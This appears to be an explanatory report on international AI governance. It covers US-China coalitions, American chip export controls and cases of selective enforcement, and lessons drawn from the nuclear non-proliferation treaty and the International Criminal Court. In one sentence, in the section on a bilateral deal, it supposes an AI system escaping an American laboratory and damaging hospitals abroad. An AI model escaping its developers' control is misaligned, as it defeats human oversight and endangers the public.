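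The charge that these initiatives are for show fits the 35-economy statement best, since many of its signatories could prefer growth to strict regulation without changing a law. It fits the ten-country group less well, because those countries include makers of essential chip components and owners of large new data centres, and they have at least named the policies they want to enforce. The coalition would have had a real effect if a member blocked a profitable sale or investment because of it. For China's organisation, the equivalent would be a member adopting a shared technical standard or receiving computing power it could not otherwise afford.

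The United States and China already host most of the world's known AI supercomputing capacity, so neither gains much computing power from its coalition. Pax Silica's other members matter more for what they supply, and the members of China's organisation matter as customers and for their votes at the UN. An agreement to limit the training of frontier models would therefore depend mostly on Washington and Beijing.

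### What a bilateral deal would mean for everyone else

For this reason, some people see a deal between the two powers as the natural starting point for wider rules. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which nearly every state later joined. The incident channel could develop similarly on a smaller scale. If the two governments agreed on what counts as a serious incident, other states could adopt the definition and later ask to receive the warnings.

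The nuclear treaty also illustrates the objection, because its two main drafters wrote rules that let them keep their weapons while most other members gave up the option of building any. A bilateral deal on AI could likewise protect the leaders' position, for example by restricting who may train the largest models. It could also leave out harms that worry other countries more. An AI system that escaped from an American laboratory might damage hospitals in Indonesia, but the channel would require a warning only to Beijing.

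Yuyuan Tantian argued that more countries should have a voice because the consequences of AI failures eventually fall on society as a whole. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that California could build trust with China first because federal cooperation may be slow. California is home to several of the leading developers, so its officials could learn a lot from such contacts. But the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and any formal agreement between California and China would need Congress's consent.

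The United States and China have so far agreed on too little for other states to copy or to object to in detail. China says it favours a central role for the UN, while Trump opposes global regulation, so Washington may prefer to keep the incident channel bilateral even if it works well. Other countries would then have to get their warnings from one of the two powers, which would give them another reason to stay close to it.

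## Where have AI rules been applied differently to allies and rivals?

The clearest cases are in American export controls on AI chips. Export controls are national laws that require a licence to send listed goods or technology to other countries. Since 2025 the United States has both tightened and loosened its chip controls, for partners as well as rivals. Some of the differences in treatment are written into the rules and others come from how officials apply them, but only a few amount to selective enforcement.

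### Unequal rules and unequal enforcement

A rule's text can set different duties for different countries. If an exporter needs a licence to ship chips to Malaysia but not to Japan, Malaysian buyers are worse off, but they can read the rule in advance and object to it. A rule can also let officials decide case by case, so they may grant one buyer a licence and refuse another. Selective enforcement means applying a rule to some states but not others in similar cases, for reasons outside the rule. A customs agency would do this if it ignored a firm it suspected of smuggling because acting might upset trade talks.

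Selective enforcement is the hardest of these to prove because proof requires two similar cases and some evidence of motive, which officials rarely put on record. American chip controls are unusual because cabinet members have argued about them in public.

| Date | American decision | How the treatment was unequal |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Diffusion Rule sorts countries into three tiers | written into the rule |
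| May 2025 | government stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule | announced non-enforcement |
| January 2026 | China becomes eligible for H200 chips | left to officials |
| July 2026 | United Arab Emirates gets easier access | written into the rule, with some decisions left to officials |
| 2025 to November 2026 | government delays blacklisting Megaspeed | apparent selective enforcement |
| November 2026 | new limits on remote access and on five countries | written into the rule, with licences left to officials |

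### The three tiers of the Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. It introduced worldwide licence requirements for the most advanced chips, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, would have had nearly free access. Most other countries would have faced caps on how much computing power they could import. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed largely shut out.

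The stated aim of the tiers, as summarised by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying it to those who accepted security safeguards. The tiers also largely followed American alliances, although Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the middle tier with India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The government published its lists of countries.

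Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department, which runs export controls, announced that it would not enforce it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions protests from industry and from American partners. Trump was in the Gulf the week of the announcement, and the United States and the UAE signed a framework for AI cooperation the same month. The timing suggests that his administration wanted to bargain with countries one by one, but this evidence is circumstantial, and the protests alone could explain the withdrawal.

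The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations until November 2026, but Commerce enforced it only for certain groups of countries and for companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under arms embargoes, such as China. Strictly speaking, this was selective enforcement of a rule that applied to everyone, but Commerce had announced the policy and applied it to whole groups of countries, so for most companies it worked much like an amendment.

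The policy was less clear for Chinese companies operating outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the May 2025 announcement created an opening to sell them advanced chips, and that nobody knows how many were sold this way. Commerce closed the opening a year later with guidance, issued over a weekend, in which its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), maintained that non-enforcement had never covered these companies. The confusion thus benefited a rival, though there is no sign that anyone in Washington intended this.

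### H200 licences for China

In December 2025, Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell China its H200, an older but still powerful chip. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse licences for such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Exporters must show that American customers have enough supply and have the chips tested in the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Another firm, Pillsbury, adds that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers.

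The security argument for selling Nvidia chips to China is that China will stay dependent on American chips and have less reason to develop its own. Nvidia lobbied hard for the sales with this argument and largely persuaded Trump, according to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). The government also takes a 25% tariff on the sales, which gives it an open financial interest in them.

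It is harder to show that Washington approved the H200 to keep relations with Beijing calm. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that Trump and Xi did not discuss chip controls at their May 2026 summit, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. China had also limited purchases itself, and reportedly no H200s had arrived in China by then.

There is better evidence that the trade truce shaped other decisions. CSIS reports that in December 2025 the administration paused plans for sanctions over a vast Chinese hacking campaign because officials feared they would endanger the trade deal. A month earlier, the United States had openly traded a security control for concessions from China, its main rival. As part of the truce, Commerce suspended until 9 November 2026 a rule that extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies (Federal Register, 2025).

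### Easier access for the United Arab Emirates

In July 2026, the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries. The UAE's government and approved companies no longer need licences for advanced AI chips. The approved companies include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42 and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence.

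Commerce gave political reasons for this change in the rule itself, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, and cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres.

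The Commerce Department also gave security reasons for the upgrade. The UAE has its own system of trade controls and has promised to prevent diversion, the resale or transfer of chips to forbidden users. An American export control officer works with local authorities there. These measures plausibly lower the risk, but the war, unlike these measures, explains why the upgrade came in July 2026.

The rule drew particular criticism for a sentence saying that Commerce intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the decision.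 The payment creates an obvious conflict of interest, but it does not show that MGX bought the favourable treatment, because Commerce had diplomatic and commercial reasons to favour the UAE anyway.

### The delay over Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, but the department did not add the company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026.

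Several officials have given accounts of the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, Defense and State departments had all wanted restrictions but only Commerce could impose them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Caputo and Curi, who interviewed six unnamed sources, report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November 2026 and that Lutnick resisted, warning that it "will start a trade war with China". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

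Trump then publicly suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood both sides, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Beijing's likely anger has no bearing on whether a company is smuggling chips, so this is the best-supported case of selective enforcement in the American controls. However, the Justice Department was running a criminal investigation, which can be a reason to wait. The evidence of selective enforcement would also be stronger if Commerce had blacklisted a closely matched company sooner.

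The US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed only after a scandal at Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Commerce posted the blacklisting within hours of his return. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) describes it as barring Megaspeed from American-made chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether it does, because Commerce left out a footnote that usually extends such bans to chips made abroad. Commerce officials replied that other regulations already cover those chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

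### New limits just before the Shenzhen meeting

The US Commerce Department announced a broader tightening of chip export controls on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia and three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen. The new controls mainly targeted remote access, through which Chinese companies that cannot import advanced chips can rent them in data centres abroad. The earlier controls did little to stop this.

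The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. The Commerce Department exempted systems that recommend products or social media posts because it considers them less of a threat.

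The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce gave the same reason for all five, a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Public evidence supports this for three of them. Singapore and Malaysia have opened their own investigations, and the companies blacklisted a week later were in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Outsiders have less evidence for judging the risk in Indonesia and Brazil, where none of the blacklisted companies was located. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in all five countries if the exporter files reports.

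The apparent political reason was the Nvidia scandal. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce skipped the usual advance notice and public comment. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own rule. This is good evidence that pressure from elsewhere in the government forced the timing. There is much less evidence that Washington wanted leverage in Shenzhen. On 20 November, the day after the summit, Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips for China were needed (Associated Press, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*).

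What a government could offer or threaten seems to have mattered at least as much in these decisions as whether it was an American ally. Singapore was a founding signatory of the American-led Pax Silica, and its police had joined American agents in checking Megaspeed in 2025, yet it ended up on the list of risky destinations. The UAE, another signatory, had investment and military help to offer and received better access. The US suspended a rule and delayed a blacklisting for China, the rival the controls were designed for, because officials feared its retaliation.

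### Who can use American models?

Washington can restrict access to models as well as chips. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models, which are the numbers needed to run a copy. The November 2026 rule abolished that category. But most foreign customers send their requests to a model that runs in the developer's data centre, so they never receive the weights.

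In 2026, the US government put a hold on Anthropic's latest models. For users in allied countries, such a hold can be more disruptive than a chip control. A Japanese bank can normally keep using chips it has already bought when the rules change, but it has no copy of a hosted model to use if access is withdrawn. The hold also showed allied governments that access to the leading models depends on US decisions in which they have no formal say.

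The hold would be selective enforcement if the government, for reasons unrelated to safety, let other American developers release equally capable models. This is worth checking because the government also has commercial disputes with AI companies over how it may use their products. A comparison would have to match models by ability, since a company's model may have been held because it was the most dangerous at the time.

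### The EU AI Act and foreign companies

The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU and makes few distinctions by nationality. Non-EU developers of general-purpose models must usually appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact. The strictest duties for such models depend on capability, and the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. On paper, a French developer above that threshold has the same safety duties as an American or Chinese one.

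The European Commission has more freedom in how it enforces these duties. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also decide whom to question first. In 2025 guidance, it warned that companies might receive more requests for information if they did not sign its voluntary code of practice. This treats companies differently, but any company can remove the reason by signing the code or explaining how else it complies.

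In September 2026, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies, a number that suggests it was not targeting one country's industry. Even a neutral inquiry would fall mostly on American and Chinese developers, because they build most of the leading models. A fairer test of bias would be whether the Commission fines an American company for something it tolerates in a European one. Information requests are not findings of fault, and there is no good public evidence so far that the Commission has treated similar companies differently because of where they come from.

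American pressure could make the European Commission more lenient towards American companies. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory towards American technology companies. If the Commission then pursued Chinese developers but not American ones for similar violations, the threat would have led to selective enforcement. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems, by contrast, benefits companies from every country.

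### A safety measure or a bargaining tool?

Governments have a sound reason to treat recipients differently, because some pose more risk than others. A chip sent to a Danish hospital is much less likely to end up in a Chinese military laboratory than one sent to a data centre with hidden owners. A uniform rule would be either too strict for the hospital or too lenient for the data centre.

Discretion can also help Washington secure cooperation that no written rule could compel. Washington cannot order the UAE to police its ports, but it can offer chips in return. It can also use threats, as when Commerce warned in the November rule that countries that tolerate evasion might face import restrictions or a lower status under the export controls. The Malaysian government's promise not to let the country be used to get around export controls came the week before that warning, so it was probably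 a response to the Megaspeed scandal.

Critics answer that a rule loses its claim to be about safety once governments can pay for exceptions with something unrelated to the danger. One way to judge a particular deal is to ask whether each condition reduces the risk the rule is supposed to address. The American deals contain a mixture:

| Condition or favour | Recipient | Does it reduce the risk of misuse? |
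|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against unauthorised remote access | Chinese buyers of H200s | yes |
| Cooperation with an American export control officer | UAE | yes |
| Cap at half of American shipments | China and Macau | partly, by limiting China's gain in computing power |
| 25% tariff | China | no |
| Investment in American data centres | UAE | no |
| Support in the war with Iran | UAE | only if military partners are less likely to leak chips |

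American export controls legally serve foreign policy as well as national security, so rewarding a military partner is within their purpose, as defenders can point out. But that breadth makes it harder to call the controls neutral. If almost any diplomatic interest is a valid ground for a licence, officials can justify nearly every decision, and other governments cannot tell whether a licence reflects a judgement about risk or a favour.

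Congress may narrow this discretion. Under one proposal, lawmakers could review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. Other proposals would have Commerce track where chips end up, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. In late November 2026, a package of such bills, with support from both parties and OpenAI, was on course to be attached to the annual defence legislation. Reviews by Congress would force officials to explain their decisions more often, although lawmakers also have local employers and political donors to consider.

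## Does selective enforcement weaken a treaty?

Selective enforcement makes breaches easier to excuse and can reduce support for a treaty, but it has seldom caused members to leave. American chip controls are too recent to show the long-term effects, so the best evidence comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, and the International Criminal Court (ICC), which opened in 2002 to prosecute individuals for war crimes and other atrocities.

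### The nuclear treaty's two classes of member

The NPT sets different duties for different members. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, may keep their weapons but must not pass them on, and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members agree never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* traces this division to a 1961 UN resolution known as the Irish Resolution, adopted when most observers expected the number of nuclear-armed states to rise sharply.

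Every member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted its unequal terms, so applying them as written is not selective enforcement. Many non-nuclear members complain that the treaty's five nuclear powers have neglected their duty to disarm, and nobody has imposed sanctions on those powers for it.

Members have also been lax about inspections. *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* (Kaplow, 2015) reports that states have 18 months after signing the treaty to bring an inspection agreement into force, but took nearly ten years on average. In 1995, only 55% of members had a full agreement. Many of the others had no nuclear industry to inspect, so the delays mostly did little harm.

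Secret experiments are a better test of whether rules are applied evenly. In 2004, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without telling inspectors. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the UN Security Council. Two years later, the board reported Iran to the Council for hiding enrichment work, and sanctions followed. South Korea had made tiny amounts, while Iran had concealed a large programme for almost two decades. Those differences matter to the treaty, but South Korea was also an American ally, which may have influenced the board's decision.

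Kaplow explains unequal enforcement by states' records on non-proliferation rather than by their alliances. He uses each state's membership of nuclear agreements to estimate how strongly it supports non-proliferation. Among states that pursued nuclear weapons, those with stronger estimated support were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities. Kaplow argues that other governments take a good record as a sign that quiet pressure will work and that the violation threatens them less. Some unequal treatment may therefore reflect a reasonable judgement about risk. But American allies also tend to join these agreements, so it is hard to separate that judgement from favouritism.

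### India, Israel and Iran

The most criticised differences are between states inside the treaty and states outside it.

| State | Position under the NPT | Nuclear weapons | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | never joined | tests in 1974 and 1998 | exemption from a main export condition, 2008 |
| Pakistan | never joined | tests in 1998 | no exemption |
| Israel | never joined | undeclared arsenal, by most accounts | no sanctions over its arsenal |
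| Iran | member since 1970 | none known | sanctions, air strikes in 2025, war from 2026 |
| North Korea | joined in 1985, left in 2003 | first test in 2006 | UN sanctions |

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear trade. The group later agreed to supply non-nuclear states only if they accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities. In September 2008, it waived this condition for India under heavy pressure from the United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner. The group's rules do not list strategic partnership as a reason for an exemption. India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and to continue its pause in testing, but kept its military facilities closed.

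Supporters of India's waiver from the suppliers' rule on nuclear trade said that India was never going to give up its weapons, so inspections at some of its reactors were better than inspections at almost none. Critics replied that nuclear trade was one of the main rewards for renouncing nuclear weapons, and India now had both. Pakistan wanted the same exemption and did not get it, though its case differed somewhat because the head of its enrichment programme had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan anyway, so the suppliers' rule remained unclear after the waiver.

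Israel never joined the NPT, so it has not broken any duty under it. Its neighbours object that they accepted inspections while Israel built an arsenal without penalty. This dispute has damaged the treaty's diplomacy. When members agreed in 1995 to extend the NPT indefinitely, they also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The 2015 review conference ended without an agreed text because the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for talks on such a zone.

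Iran did join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and it has been treated the most harshly. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had breached its inspection duties. Israel attacked the next day, and American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association expects Iran to come out of the war with the knowledge, and probably the key materials, to build a bomb. In November 2026, Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

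### The court and its two best-known warrants

The ICC can prosecute its members' citizens for crimes committed anywhere, and anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory. Russia, Israel and the United States are not members, but their citizens can still face charges.

In March 2023, the court issued a warrant for the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, over the alleged deportation of Ukrainian children. In November 2024, it issued one for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over alleged crimes in Gaza that included using starvation as a method of warfare. Both men led non-member states, and in both cases the court's authority rested on where the alleged crimes took place. Governments were less consistent. President Biden called the warrant for Putin justified and the one for Netanyahu outrageous. France supported the court's case against Putin but argued that Netanyahu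 had immunity as the leader of a non-member state, an argument that would also protect Putin.

Members of the International Criminal Court are legally required to arrest anyone under its warrant who enters their territory. But Mongolia, which gets nearly all its fuel from Russia, hosted Putin in September 2024 without arresting him, and Hungary did the same with Netanyahu in April 2025. The court's judges found both countries in breach. Neither suffered a serious penalty, since the court has no police and other members took no strong action. The warrants have still had some effect, as Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in Johannesburg because South Africa would have been obliged to arrest him.

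The United States has gone much further than refusing to cooperate. By September 2026, it had imposed sanctions on 13 ICC officials, according to YAC News' *US prepares to sanction the ICC* (2026). AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026) reports that they included the court's president, Tomoko Akane. In October, the Trump administration announced sanctions on the whole court. Reuters' *Trump sanctions entire ICC over Netanyahu warrant* (2026) links these sanctions to the warrants for Israeli leaders. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to dismantle the court "piece by piece, until Americans are threatened no longer", according to AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026).

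From 7 April 2027, the sanctions will punish companies and individuals that provide services to the court. *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) reports that the court's members have already moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague and cut it from 11 days to 8, partly because of sanctions and visa restrictions.

Washington wants the International Criminal Court to have power only over citizens of its member states. The court's 125 members have no concrete plan to change its statute, but several diplomats said privately that members could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). A concession on that point to protect Netanyahu could also protect Putin. On 7 December, the members unanimously approved terms for diplomatic contacts with Washington (van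 den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*).

### How unequal treatment could do harm

If selective enforcement weakens a treaty, it does so first by reducing the reward for compliance. A state that renounces nuclear weapons expects trade and greater security in return. It has less reason to comply if a state outside the treaty gets the trade anyway, or if a member without a bomb is attacked.

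Selective enforcement would make shaming less effective. An accusation hurts a government when others conclude that it behaves worse than its peers. If the accusers tolerate the same conduct from their allies, other governments may conclude only that the accused is not one of those allies.

The violator could also publicly excuse its breach as a protest against a biased rule, and governments that would rather avoid costly sanctions could repeat the argument. With fewer states willing to punish breaches, other states would have less reason to comply.

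Iran's case shows how selective enforcement could weaken a treaty and why the effect is hard to prove. Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, argues that the attacks on nuclear sites exposed the failures of international safeguards. That argument gives Iran a public excuse to leave the treaty. But a country under attack has reason to want a nuclear deterrent even if its attackers treat all countries alike. If Iran leaves, nobody will be able to say how much of the decision was due to the war and how much to the double standard.

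### Have members left or cheated?

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* counts only one withdrawal, North Korea's, in the NPT's first 50 years. No member left over the waiver for India. That is evidence against the most alarming predictions, though a disappointed member has less drastic options than leaving.

A count of withdrawals can miss members that stay in a treaty and cheat, as Iraq did under the NPT. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though it was under IAEA safeguards. Diplomats saw the raid as an attack on the inspection system as well as on Iraq. The treaty kept its members, and most observers considered its next review conference, in 1985, a success. But Iraq was secretly working on a bomb, and some of the work took place next to buildings that inspectors visited. Other governments learned the full extent only after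 the 1991 Gulf War, though Iraq may well have wanted a bomb even without the raid.

Two states have left the ICC, and in both cases the charge of bias looks more like an excuse than the main reason. African governments complained for years that the court prosecuted only Africans, and in 2016 Burundi, Gambia and South Africa announced that they would leave. Gambia and South Africa changed their minds, but Burundi, whose own government the court's prosecutor was examining, left. The Philippines left in 2019, after the prosecutor had begun examining killings in its war on drugs.

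### Did the nuclear treaty restrain anyone?

Unequal enforcement of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) matters less if the treaty never restrained any state, and researchers disagree about whether it did. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* summarises 13 quantitative studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

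The treaty's effect is hard to measure because states choose whether to join. Some members never wanted nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted them but joined under pressure and then found it hard to build a bomb under inspection. In others, a new government regretted its predecessor's decision to join but feared that expelling inspectors would reveal its plans. All three kinds of state appear in the data as members without weapons, although the treaty restrained only the last two.

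Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its known circumstances, and then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. The estimated probability that a state pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

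CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that any such method can settle the question. Governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide that aim, so the matched states may still have had different aims. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

Even if the estimate is right, it measures only the effect of membership under the enforcement that actually took place. The result makes it unlikely that selective enforcement has made the NPT useless, but the treaty could still have worked better if governments had enforced it evenly.

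### Charges of hypocrisy and support for punishment

Experiments can isolate one part of the harm, the effect of a public excuse. In 2021, researchers surveyed 2,452 American adults online about two imaginary events in 2027. In one, a foreign government mistreated refugees. In the other, it secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In both scenarios, the US government condemned the conduct and threatened punishment.

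The researchers randomly varied whether the offender was Russia, Turkey or Germany, and how it replied. Some respondents read that it had no comment, others that it denied the charge, and others that it accused the United States of double standards. The last reply came in three versions, which reduced support by different amounts compared with no comment:

| American conduct cited in the reply | Approval of the US response | Support for sanctions |
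|---|---|---|
| similar and recent | down 18 points | down 10 points |
| similar but decades old | down 13 points | down 9 points |
| unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | down 7 points | no significant change |

Accusing the United States of hypocrisy lowered approval about as much when the accusation came from Russia, an adversary, as when it came from Germany, an ally. Such a charge gives people information about their own government, so they may not need to trust the country making it. The researchers attributed nearly a third of the fall in approval to a loss of American credibility on the issue, and much smaller shares to a sense that the two countries were morally equal or that the United States was the wrong enforcer.

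A second experiment, with 3,200 adults in January 2022, tested replies from the US government. None of the replies about election interference made a significant difference, including the claim that American interference had promoted democracy. On refugees, a reply that admitted fault and described improvements recovered 11 points of approval, and one that pointed to America's wider record on the issue recovered 8.

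These results support the idea that double standards make it harder to win support for punishment, but they probably overstate the effect. Respondents read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation, while governments usually dispute such charges. The experiments also measured public opinion in one country, and governments often impose sanctions that few voters notice.

In other experiments on military aggression and human rights abuses, Americans were less willing to punish a state that denied the act or argued that the law did not apply to it. Replies from international organisations fully cancelled the effect of denials but only partly cancelled that of the legal argument. This is a problem for the ICC, because Washington's main argument against the court is also that the law does not apply to the United States.

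### Why imperfect enforcement may be better than none

Defenders of the nuclear regime can point to its results. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also joined, and gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. All four did so while Israel kept its arsenal without penalty. According to CSIS, no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

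Predictions of collapse also have a poor record. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the CIA reported that confidence in the NPT was falling, and after the treaty's first review conference in 1975, many experts expected unchecked proliferation. Potter argues in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* that many forecasts of a proliferation cascade rest on assumptions with little basis in research on why states gave up the bomb.

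Uneven enforcement can still deter because each government cares most about its own chance of punishment. A state with no powerful protector gains little from knowing that India got a waiver. Having a protector does not always help either. In the 1970s, the United States was able to press South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret nuclear weapons work because both depended on it for their defence. The ICC also obtained a defendant it could not have seized by itself when the Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, in March 2025. Domestic rivalry made the arrest possible, as Duterte had fallen out with his successor's political family.

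A rule that had to be applied equally to all states might also go unenforced. The United States has done more than most states to enforce the NPT, and it would hardly have taken on that role if it had meant sanctioning Israel. Supporters of equal treatment would have to find another state with the power and the will to enforce the treaty in its place.

This defence is convincing for weapons that are hard to build and for states that depend on an enforcer. It is less convincing for the ICC, which needs many governments to make arrests and lacks consistent support from any great power. The good nuclear record also has other possible causes. Many states stayed non-nuclear because an ally promised to defend them, or because a weapons programme was expensive and dangerous. A regime can also look stable for decades before a large failure. If Iran left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb,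 and some of its neighbours followed, the number of nuclear states would be much less reassuring.

### Comparisons with AI

CSIS suggests that understanding how the NPT works could help with treaties on other technologies, including autonomous weapons. Part of its explanation is that governments fear attracting attention if they expel inspectors. Existing AI arrangements have no inspectors, so a government could abandon an AI commitment with much less risk of discovery. Supply controls may also work less well for autonomous weapons, since some are easy to buy or build, as Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute points out.

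*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI governance from arms control treaties that states signed but did not ratify. It opens with President Trump's announcement in April 2019 that the United States would withdraw from the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had signed but never ratified. The United States has also signed but not yet ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention. If Washington criticised another country's use of AI under that convention, the other country could easily reply that the convention does not yet bind the United States.

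## When is it in a state's interest to keep a commitment?

A state has an interest in keeping a commitment when breaking it would leave it worse off. No court or police force stands above states, so the penalty for breaking an agreement has to come from the other parties. An agreement therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it given what the others will do.

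Two small models show when keeping a commitment is in a state's interest. In one, two rivals could each gain by cheating the other, as the United States and China could if they agreed to limit frontier AI. In the other, ten states all benefit from restraint, whether or not they exercise it themselves. The payoffs are invented round numbers, so the models can show which conditions matter but not how long a real agreement would last.

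### Two rivals

Suppose two states choose in every round, for example every three months, whether to hold back their AI programmes or race. One state's payoff from a round depends on both choices:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | R = 3 | 0 |
| State races | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, a state scores higher by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. The Dutch defence minister invoked this prisoner's dilemma at A Coruña.

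Repeating the game can change the outcome, because a state that cheats today may lose its rival's restraint tomorrow. According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, this repeated game has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In a simple version, each state holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, and races from then on.

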